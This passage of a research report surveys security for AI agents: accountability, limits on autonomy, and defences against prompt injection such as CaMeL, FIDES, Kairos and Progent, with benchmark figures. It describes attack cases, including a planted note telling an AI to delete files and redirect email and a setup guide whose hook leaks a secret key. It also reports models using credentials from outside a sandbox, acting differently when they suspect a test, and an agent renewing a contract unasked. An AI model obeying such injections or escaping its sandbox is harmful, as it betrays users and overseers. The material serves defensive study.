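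### The concepts need rebuilding

A wrong payment also raises the question of who is responsible, which a group of security and privacy researchers thinks existing concepts cannot answer. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop in Valencia from 11 to 13 March 2026. Thirty experts from universities, companies and governments spent the first day on likely uses of agents and the problems these could cause, the second on obstacles to solving those problems, and the third on research that might help.

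The resulting article says that the concepts of consent, contextual integrity, traceability, certification and vulnerability date from a time when systems were bounded and predictable and their actions could be attributed to a person or organisation. It concludes that agents break these assumptions, so the concepts need "reconceptualisation rather than refinement".

Attribution becomes difficult because an agent seldom has a single maker. One company may have trained the email assistant's model, another may have written the harness, and a third may run the connector to the accounting system, while the user chose the permissions. A wrong payment can result from all four together. European law assigns duties to roles, such as controller and processor in the GDPR, or provider and deployer in the EU's AI Act, and these roles don't map neatly onto a chain of actions. The logs that would explain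 the payment may belong to another company, and they may not show whether a person or an agent acted. Each delegation from one agent to another makes the cause harder to trace. More logging would help, but it would also collect more personal data, a conflict that Jenkins and colleagues call the traceability paradox.

The same gaps weaken human oversight. Jenkins and colleagues argue that a supervisor needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and correcting problems. A supervisor who sees only the assistant's final summary lacks that information, because the decisive event may have been a tool call 40 steps earlier.

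A certificate is useful if the product that customers receive behaves like the one the assessors examined. But an agent can pass an assessment and then behave differently because its developer updates it, a tool changes, or it starts working with agents that weren't in the test. It may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Jenkins and colleagues regard this unpredictability as inherent to agents and don't expect better tests to remove it. They conclude that one-time certification is insufficient and that assessors need to keep auditing agents in use, although methods for doing so at scale are at an early stage. Auditors may need AI systems to keep up with the work, and somebody would then have to vouch for those systems.

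The workshop identified gaps but did not rule out closing them by adapting the old principles, and several of its own proposals are such adaptations. Jenkins and colleagues suggest hard-coded gates around certain actions, which is what a reference monitor provides. They also suggest role-based access to logs, cryptographic checks that nobody has altered the logs, and rules on when a changed agent needs a new certificate. On responsibility, they write that the task is "not simply to create accountability" from nothing, but to make existing duties work along the whole supply chain.

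Continuous assurance isn't a new idea either. The duty in Article 25 of the GDPR lasts as long as the processing does, and the US Defense Department's DevSecOps design already calls for assessing a system's risks after officials have approved it. Ordinary software can also be certified and still untrustworthy, as the signed but tampered SolarWinds update showed. This happens more often with agents, and they leave less evidence, which is a reason to check them more often. To show that the concept itself has failed, critics would need a case in which investigators could not establish what had gone wrong even with more frequent checks and fuller records.

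A workshop provides weak evidence that refining the old principles is not enough, because it collects informed opinion. The organisers also used a language model to help summarise the moderators' notes and group similar themes. The participants disagreed about contextual integrity. Some wanted to discard it because agents work in several settings at once and no settled norms exist yet, while others thought its basic idea was sound and wanted to change how people apply it. The article leaves open whether the existing vocabulary of security and privacy is sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that refinement is not enough.

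### Autonomy itself should be limited

Both previous views assume that agents will keep gaining independence. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) question that assumption in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They wrote the paper at Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's test agents later broke into. They sort AI systems into five levels by how much of the program's behaviour the model determines. The examples here apply the levels to email.

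| Level | What the model determines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | It summarises a message that the program passes to it |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | It sorts messages into invoices and everything else |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what values | It calls the payment function with an account and an amount |
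| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and when to stop | It works through the mailbox until it has paid every invoice |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes its own program to pay through the bank's website |

Mitchell and colleagues considered 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and sustainability. For each, they used research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports to judge how the benefits and risks change with each level of autonomy. The risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy. Developers control the code that agents at the first four levels can run, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can introduce vulnerabilities that its developers did not foresee. Errors also build up from step to step.

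Mitchell and colleagues support the case for human control with a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews had rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The paper recommends semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control and can refuse an action.

Mitchell and colleagues say they found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but they report that assistance to users increases with each level of autonomy. The paper also defines a fully autonomous agent in two ways. In its list of levels, the term covers any system in which the model creates and runs new code. That would include the coding agents many programmers now use every day, so Mitchell and colleagues would be opposing a whole category of established products and would need stronger evidence than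 a review of foreseeable harms. In the introduction, the system must be able to do this "beyond predefined constraints". By this narrower definition, a coding agent inside a well-made sandbox is only semi-autonomous, and the argument comes close to the position of the researchers who want to apply the old principles.

In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview. Its engineers divide the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows with a model's abilities and access. For Mythos Preview, the engineers judged the possible damage too high. Business Standard's *Claude Fable 5 explained* describes it as a model for finding vulnerabilities and, in some cases, ways to exploit them. Anthropic therefore restricted it to vetted organisations,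 such as infrastructure providers and cyberdefence teams, under Project Glasswing. The decision restricted access to the model rather than its autonomy, but like Mitchell and colleagues' proposal, it set the limit before deployment.

Not deploying agents means giving up their benefits. Anthropic's engineers say that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude access that would let it take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and they credit it with making the company's developers more productive. They expect the case for adoption to become much stronger as agents take on work that used to need a person or a team, provided that developers can make the products safe.

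In cybersecurity, restricting a model can also hold back the people who repair software. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks says that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". Glasswing had about 200 partners by June, up from about 50.

That month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model, and pass them to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to selected users. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos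 5* records that access to both was suspended on 12 June, after a US export-control directive. By November their successor, Fable 5.2, was broadly available.

This sequence shows that a company can hold a model back and release a comparable one once it has better safeguards. The delay may still have been necessary, because Anthropic used the time to improve those safeguards while its partners got a head start on securing their systems. Other developers have imposed temporary limits too. OpenAI paused a large training run when it introduced new safety and security requirements, and restarted it on 28 August. It also strengthened its protections against unauthorised actions before releasing its Astra model.

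Fable 5's classifiers mainly address users who ask for dangerous help. They do little about an agent that oversteps its limits unprompted, which is closer to what worries Mitchell and colleagues. At launch, Anthropic rated the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low, but a later test was less reassuring. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

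The general public thus received the version of the model with the worst of these results, although there is no reason to expect the same rate in an ordinary, intact sandbox. The fall to 3.1% in a few months is evidence that developers can train much of this behaviour away. But it may overstate the improvement, because the 5.2 models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

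Keeping people in control also has a weakness. A rule that limits an agent's autonomy achieves little if the person in charge approves every request, and users of Claude Code approved nearly all the permission requests they saw.

### Five questions on which the views part

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that models are infallible or that sandboxes are useless. The disagreements come down to five questions.

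1. **Can trusted instructions be kept apart from untrusted data?** Researchers who want to apply the old principles hope for a separation as reliable as a prepared statement. Those who rely on the model's judgement answer that an agent often needs to follow instructions it finds in the data.
2. **Can an agent's permissions be set before its task is known?** Least privilege works only if somebody can tell what a task requires. People who decide in advance may allow too much or too little, and researchers disagree about whether a model may decide instead.
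3. **Can human approval serve as a safeguard?** Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep the power to refuse. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts human error among the weaknesses that a design must allow for.
4. **Do purpose limits, data minimisation and consent survive open-ended tasks?** European data protection law expects a controller to decide the purpose before processing starts. The Valencia workshop's conclusion is that consent and its related concepts need replacing, while a regulator has to apply the law as it stands.
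5. **Can testing before release vouch for an agent?** A release gate assumes that an approved version will keep behaving as it did in the tests. Jenkins and colleagues reject that assumption for agents, whereas AWS would let an agent earn more autonomy by passing continued evaluations.

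## Can trusted instructions be kept apart from untrusted data?

Language models have no equivalent of a prepared statement, which keeps database commands separate from data, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a separation that depends on the model. Several research groups have therefore built the separation into the surrounding software. They have a model decide what to do before it reads anything an attacker could have written, and they track where each piece of data came from. This can stop every attack in a test, but it also stops the agent from doing some legitimate jobs. Much of the disagreement about this approach is over how common those jobs are.

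### Six patterns for narrow agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to reliably guarantee this, so they describe six patterns for agents with narrower jobs.

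| Pattern | How it works | Example | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A customer service bot that can only link to an order or a settings page | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Read today's calendar, then email it to the boss | Change the body of the email |
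| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools examines each file and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Find this month's invoices in a folder | Get its own file counted as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Find an address in a document and write to it | Supply a false address |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which then runs on the data | The calendar task as a three-line program | Change values, but not the program |
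| Context-minimisation | The software deletes the user's words once it has turned them into a query | A car dealer's bot that quotes prices from a database | Influence the query, but not the wording of the quote |

Most of these patterns stop hostile text from determining the agent's actions, but the text can still supply details of those actions. If the plan is to pay the account named in each invoice, an attacker can use a hidden comment to put their own account number into a payment the agent was already going to make.

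### CaMeL step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, presents CaMeL, which combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns with a check on the details. The programmer Simon Willison, who proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023, welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), after what he called "alarmingly little progress towards a robust solution".

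Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planner model receives the user's request, but none of the data, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, here called the extractor. The extractor has no tools and returns its answer in a set format, such as an email address.
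4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, together with a label that records where the value came from and who may read it. The planner never sees the contents.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool. The policy is a short function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the notes contain both its title and Bob's address. The planner might write this program:

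```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
title = extract("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = find_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose also that the policy for sending email allows a recipient if either the address came from the user or its owner already has permission to read the attachment.

If nobody has tampered with the notes, the extractor returns Bob's address and the title of a budget report. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the notes, which several people can edit, so the address fails the first test. But Bob already has access to the budget report, so the email goes out.

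Now suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes that tells any AI model reading them to delete the project folder and replace Bob's address with the attacker's own. The deletion cannot happen, because the planner wrote the program without seeing the notes and the extractor has no tools. The extractor may well return the false address, but the interpreter will refuse the call, because the address came from the notes and its owner has no right to read the report.

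The same policy would block the email if Bob were an outside consultant without access to the report, even though the user wanted to send it to him. The user could solve this by typing Bob's address into the request. The attacker could still use the added line to make the extractor return a different title, and Bob would then receive the wrong document if he was allowed to read it.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, reaches the same conclusion about dual-LLM designs in general. An injection cannot add a tool call, but it can make the plan use a wrong answer. In one example, a version without labels leaks private notes because the extractor copies them into a reply that the plan then sends. Labels prevent that leak, but they are not enough for every plan. If a plan emails one address when the notes mention a merger and another when they don't, each recipient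 learns something about the notes even though neither message contains any text from them.

CaMeL's software has had gaps of this kind. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, reports two that Garby and colleagues identified. First, the interpreter could leave a variable marked as trusted although its value depended on an untrusted condition. For example, a program might set a variable to "no" and change it to "yes" only if a secret condition holds. If the condition fails, the variable stays marked as trusted, but the "no" still reveals the answer. The other gap was in the loop that retries after an error, because the pattern of failures can reveal information. Such leaks are much smaller than a stolen document, but an attacker who can cause many of them could piece together something longer, such as a password.

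### How FIDES combines labels

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks data, but it applies the same few rules to every tool. It gives each piece of data two labels (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

If the software derives a value *z* from *x* and *y*, it combines their labels with an operation called a join, written ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*). The join always gives the more restrictive result:

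- **Integrity:** trusted data combined with untrusted data becomes untrusted.
- **Confidentiality:** only people who could read both inputs may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read a report, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read an email, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of the two.

Policies then check the planned action against the labels. The decision to take a consequential action, such as a payment, must be based on trusted data. A message may be sent only if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers.

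These rules cause trouble in an ordinary agent loop. Nobody can reliably tell which words in a prompt influenced a model's output, so the safe choice is to give the output the combined label of everything in the prompt. The prompt includes every earlier tool result, so once the email assistant has opened one message from a stranger, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, including its decision to pay a genuine invoice. The list of people permitted to read its output also shrinks with every confidential document it opens, until perhaps only the user is left.

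Costa and colleagues added these labels to an ordinary GPT-4o agent, enforced the policies, and tested it on AgentDojo, whose 97 tasks cover four simulated settings. With no attack under way, the agent's completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks, from 93.3% to 20% on tasks in the messaging app Slack, and from 75% to 37% on office tasks. The rate did not fall on travel tasks, because many of them use tools that the policies allow even after the agent has read untrusted text.

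FIDES limits the spread of restrictive labels by hiding data. If a tool result would make the prompt's label more restrictive, the software puts it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For example, it might hide an email's subject and body but leave trusted details visible. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, use an extractor to query its contents, or open it and work under the added restrictions.

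### Exceptions to the labels

Some tasks are impossible if labels can never be relaxed, so information-flow control allows two kinds of exception. Endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted, and declassification lets confidential data reach someone who was not on its list of permitted readers.

FIDES can endorse an answer based on its form. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check the latest three emails for a meeting request and add it to the calendar if there is one. The planner asks the extractor whether there is a request, and the software allows only yes or no as output. A policy can let the planner act on this answer because a single bit of information cannot contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the extractor puts the date, time and names in a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. A hostile email could still create a false calendar entry,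 but it could not make the planner forward the mailbox.

Declassification can depend on who decided to release the data. If the user asks the assistant to send a confidential report to an outside lawyer, a policy can allow it because the decision came from the user's words. The policy would block the same call if the model had made it after reading a stranger's email.

PRUDENTIA, an agent that Microsoft researchers built on top of FIDES, can also ask the user to endorse data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list. If the user endorses the email once, the agent can work through the list, whereas an agent that simply opened it would need separate approval for all ten actions. However, the endorsement covers the whole email, including any text that the mail program does not display.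 Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar option for declassification because whether somebody should see private information usually depends on the case.

FIDES also does not guarantee complete secrecy. It blocks direct flows of data, but an observer who can see the order of the agent's tool calls might still infer something. Costa and colleagues rejected a stricter standard, non-interference, as too restrictive because in practice it would bar the agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

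*SPA* (2026) compares the two styles of policy. CaMeL's separate policies for each tool can express conditions that simple labels cannot, but security depends on every policy being written correctly. FIDES depends less on individual policies and more on accurate labels.

Both designs trust the user, the planner and the tools. A poisoned connector description would therefore reach the planner directly, and neither design is meant to stop that.

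### Two benchmarks, two verdicts

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. That would be a small loss for a design that blocks injections however they are worded.

Two later groups found that CaMeL completed far fewer tasks. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, ran it with GPT-4.1 and measured a completion rate of 38.0%, against 82.7% with no defence. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports 29 of 97 tasks, or 29.9%. The reruns support the original finding that the design is secure, since at most 0.2% of attacks succeeded. Differences in the underlying models probably explain part of the gap in completed tasks, because planning around hidden variables is difficult. FIDES, for example, completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with the reasoning model o1. Hempel and colleagues also ran every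 defence without a user who could approve a blocked step. The 77% is therefore better read as what CaMeL can achieve under favourable conditions than as what a developer should expect.

With its policies switched on, FIDES let no injection attack succeed on AgentDojo. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found that none was real. FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same policies with GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1. However, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it would have to label more of its data as untrusted and complete fewer tasks, or risk missing a field that attackers use.

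CaMeL did far worse on *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), where it completed none of the tasks with any of the twelve models tested, though no attack succeeded either. The benchmark combines 60 open-ended tasks in online shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life with hostile instructions to make 560 attack cases. Its tasks average 7.1 steps and about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications on AgentDojo.

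Except for Meta SecAlign, the AgentDojo figures below are Hempel and colleagues' measurements with GPT-4.1, and the AgentDyn figures are Li and colleagues' measurements with GPT-4o. Meta SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore instructions in data. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result, and Progent restricts tool calls with rules that a model derives from the task.

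| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 47.0% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 87.6% | 44.6% | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Progent | 78.2% | 11.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign | – | 1.9% | 55.0% | 9.0% |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack. An attack success rate of zero means little if the agent completes no tasks, because an agent that does nothing would also score zero.

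Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of task. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. A typical AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay a bill in a named file, so the planner can tell from the request alone that it must read the file and then send money. In AgentDyn, a bank might reply to a payment request that the amount exceeds 500 dollars and that it has emailed a one-time code. CaMeL's planner writes its program before the bank replies, so the program has no step for fetching the code. A planner could add a branch for this obstacle in advance, but it can't foresee every obstacle.

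Better planning cannot solve the most extreme cases. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the design to agents that operate a computer's screen, points out that untrusted data sometimes specifies the actions itself, as when a user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email asks. The planner must read the email to know what to do, but then it is no longer isolated from untrusted data.

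Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's tasks as dependent on data, more than three times Li and colleagues' count. Their broader definition covers any task where different data would call for different actions or a different final answer. A program with a few conditions can handle some of these tasks. Many of FIDES's failures on the banking tasks were by design, because the task was to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

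### How far to trust AgentDyn

CaMeL scored zero on AgentDyn partly because Li and colleagues built the benchmark so that all 60 tasks require the agent to replan and include a helpful instruction from a third party. The result shows that a fixed program cannot do such tasks, but not how often people ask for them. AgentDojo has the opposite bias, toward tasks that a fixed program can do.

Li and colleagues also instructed the agents to complete every task without asking the user, because the agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation. Deployed products can let agents ask, so a defence that blocks a doubtful step and refers it to the user would do better than these figures suggest.

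Some of the helpful instructions would make a careful person hesitate. In one, a friend's email recommends a website that gives discount coupons to anyone who enters the email address of their shopping account. In another, a friend asks for a new light bulb and includes a username and password for paying. An agent that refused to follow such messages would lose marks, though refusing isn't obviously wrong.

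Meta SecAlign's lead is also less impressive than it looks. The Llama model it is based on completed only 10% of the tasks, and 11.9% of attacks on it succeeded. Training raised the completion rate more than fivefold but reduced attack success by only about three percentage points. The larger change probably reflects better tool use more than better resistance to attacks.

The main results use older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Li and colleagues chose them because newer models have probably seen the standard attack wording in training, which would hide weaknesses in the defences. Newer models with no added defence completed more tasks than Meta SecAlign and were less vulnerable to the standard attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks, and the attack succeeded against it 0.9% of the time. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 65% and 0.4%. Attacks that Li and colleagues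 wrote specifically for these scenarios succeeded more often, 3.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.1% against GPT-5 mini.

These figures favour relying on the model's judgement, but only against weak attackers. Li and colleagues describe their own attacks as relatively weak against the latest models. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that uses a language model to keep rewriting its injections and learns only whether each one worked. PIGuard, a detector that had blocked every standard attack on an agent based on GPT-4o mini, let 28% of the rewritten ones through. Progent remained effective in that test. The paper concluded that some defences, especially system-level ones, protect agents even from an attacker who adapts.

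When the tasks were sorted by how much the user had specified, attacks succeeded much more often on those where the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever a document said. This is the same kind of task that CaMeL's planner cannot handle. A user who says "follow the instructions in John's email" gives that email the user's own authority, so the boundary between instructions and data no longer separates John from an attacker.

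### Getting the lost tasks back

Later designs try to recover some of the lost work without giving up the separation entirely. Before the planner's program runs, CaMeLoT models every path the program could take and checks whether any path breaks a rule, for example by disconnecting a company computer without approval. If one does, the planner receives that path and can write a better program. This saves work and allows plans to be fixed when they need only a small change, but the planner still has to foresee the task.

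PRUDENTIA tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. On AgentDojo, with the model o3-mini and no human help, it completed 59.1% of tasks, against 50.1% for FIDES and 35.5% for an ordinary agent with the same labels. An agent that needed permission for every consequential action completed 24.3%. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this last agent is the fair comparison, because products without such labels commonly ask for confirmation. If a benchmark lets an undefended agent act without asking, the agent's score includes tasks that would have needed its users' approval. The argument is sound for products that ask often, but less so for those whose users have turned confirmation off.

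When a policy blocks a step, the monitor in *APPA* (2026) searches for a permitted way to continue, such as completing a missing prerequisite or getting a ruling from someone authorized to give one. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats such "controlled continuation" as a separate research direction.

SecureClaw keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result. It completed 59 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL in the same comparison. Of 629 attacks, 4 succeeded.

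Kairos goes further by postponing difficult decisions. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and monitors everything that crosses the boundary, so a script that the agent wrote gets the same check as a normal tool call. Its policy has three possible answers: release the action, refuse it, or hold it while the agent continues. Hempel and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that follows a hostile setup guide:

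1. The guide tells the agent to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever the programmer saves a version of the code. Legitimate projects use hooks too, so the policy holds the change and applies it only to a temporary copy of the files.
2. The agent carries on with its work in the copy. When it saves a version, the hook runs and tries to send the programmer's secret key to an outside server.
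3. The policy refuses to let the key out.
4. A separate language model reviews the held change, together with what happened next, and discards the hook. The programmer's real files never contained it.

The reviewing model can decide only the cases the policy left open and can't overrule a refusal. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks, slightly more than with no defence, and attack success fell from 47.0% to 2.7%. When the reviewer was switched off and every doubtful action was refused, security was about the same but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks.

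On AgentDyn, Kairos cut attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%. It completed 51.7% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 53.3% with no defence. But during attacks it completed only 37.1% of the users' tasks, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent, because later steps often depended on an action that Kairos had put on hold.

Hempel and colleagues tested their own design, ran each configuration once and used simulated tools instead of a real virtual machine. Kairos's guarantee is also narrower than CaMeL's. It ensures that nothing leaves the machine unchecked, but whether the right things leave depends partly on a model that reads untrusted text. When attackers rewrote their injections, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, mainly on tasks in which the user had given a document authority, the weakness that Ma and colleagues had found.

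It is unclear whether any widely used product has adopted one of these designs. Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for FIDES, which makes adoption easier but doesn't show that it has happened. Kolluri and colleagues describe OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot as relying on user confirmation before consequential actions, though these products may also use some tracking that their makers have not described. One obstacle to adoption is token use, as CaMeL's developers report that it uses nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. Labelling the data is probably a larger obstacle, because somebody has to decide how far to trust every email, file and web page that a company's agents might read.

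### An experiment that would settle it

The existing benchmarks disagree mainly because their makers chose different tasks. A decisive test would start with perhaps 1,000 requests drawn at random, with users' consent, from records of real email, office and coding assistants. Independent reviewers would count how many an agent could plan from the request alone, how many need a decision based on data, and in how many the user tells the agent to follow someone else's instructions. These counts would settle much of the disagreement before anyone ran an agent.

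The researchers would then give one current model the same tasks in four set-ups: with no defence beyond its training, with a fixed program as in CaMeL, with labels and endorsement as in FIDES, and with held actions as in Kairos. Several conditions would keep the comparison fair:

- People who have not seen the attacks write the labels and policies, and finish before the attackers begin.
- The attackers know which defence they face and can rewrite their injections after each failure.
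- Each set-up faces at least 3,000 independent attempts. If none succeeds, the true rate for that kind of attack is probably below 0.1%, by a standard rule of thumb for such counts. AgentDyn's 560 cases can only rule out rates above about 0.5%.
- Agents may ask the user questions, and the results show how many tasks each set-up completes with none, with one and with several.

If the fixed program or the labels completed nearly as many tasks as the undefended agent, with no more than a question or two per task, developers would have little reason to leave the separation to the model. If a large share of real requests depended on instructions in the data, strict separation would suit only narrow agents, and the rest would need either Kairos's limited reviewer or the model's own training. Developers would choose between those two by comparing the number of successful attacks out of 3,000. If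 the trained model alone let through no more attacks than the reviewer did, the extra software would be hard to justify for tasks where a mistake is easy to undo.

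## Can an agent's permissions be set before its task is known?

Tight permissions limit the damage when the separation of instructions from data fails and an agent obeys a hidden instruction. The developer of a phone app can set its permissions once because the app has a fixed purpose, but an agent receives its tasks in everyday language, often with too little detail to determine what access each task needs.

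In an example from *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email. Before the agent opens the email, the request justifies only a search for it. The list turns out to include posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the agent now needs to read the mailbox and write to Slack. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would require permission to send email. The legitimate reason for more access and the malicious one both come from text in an email.

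Permissions can also be too broad without an attacker. In OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an invoice agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoices moving. The vendor and amount may pass the company's checks, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody requested. An employee would probably have raised it with a manager, and a conventional program would have stopped because no rule covered the case.

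Developers have tried to write rules that change as the task proceeds, to forbid dangerous combinations of access, to issue credentials that expire when the task ends, and to confine the agent so that a wrong permission does less harm.

### Rules for each tool call

Progent sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, with conditions on the values the agent passes to it. Partway through Alice's to-do list, the policy would look like this in simplified notation:

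```
allow search_emails   when sender = "alice@gmail.com"
                       and subject = "TODOs for the week"
allow read_emails     when recent = 20
allow get_slack_info
allow send_slack_msg  when to = "alice"
```

Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, and a "forbid" rule overrides an "allow" rule. The instruction to forward the inbox needs `send_email`, which is not on the list, so the call fails. The agent receives an error message with the reason and continues the summary.

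The policy reaches this state in several steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a policy that allows only the search for Alice's email.
2. The agent finds the email. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack.
3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one refused. It does, so the change needs approval.
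4. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the model proposes to allow posts only to that name. The solver finds no newly allowed call, so Progent applies the change automatically.
5. The agent reads the planted instruction. If the text fools the model into proposing a rule for sending email, the solver flags the change, and whoever approves changes can refuse it.

Progent applies a new policy without approval only if the current policy already allows every call that the new one would allow. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore shrink but not grow, whatever the model reads. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It covers changes to the policy but not the first version, which they assume comes from a harmless request. That assumption fails when a user pastes in a stranger's prompt, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

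With GPT-4o, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, the success rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. These runs simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so monotonic confinement contributed nothing to the figures. The results show that GPT-4o mostly wrote sensible policies for these tasks. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates were expansions.

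In another variant of Progent, the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, and attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the clear goals in many of the benchmark's requests. Progent completed only 6.7% of tasks on AgentDyn, whose tasks change as they proceed.

### Independent tests of Progent

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that served as both the agent and the policy writer. They ran eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, three times each. Average attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then attacked the policy writer by presenting the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, which succeeded 2.6% of the time.

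This is encouraging, but the test was narrow. No attack succeeded on the office tasks even without a defence, so the result rests on 16 tasks in banking and Slack. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey it. They did not try automated optimisation, or an attack that uses only calls the policy already allows, which is the obvious way around a system like Progent. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds its products on this type of defence.

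In this test, the defense reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. A stronger model would probably write better policies and lose fewer tasks, as one did in the original experiment.

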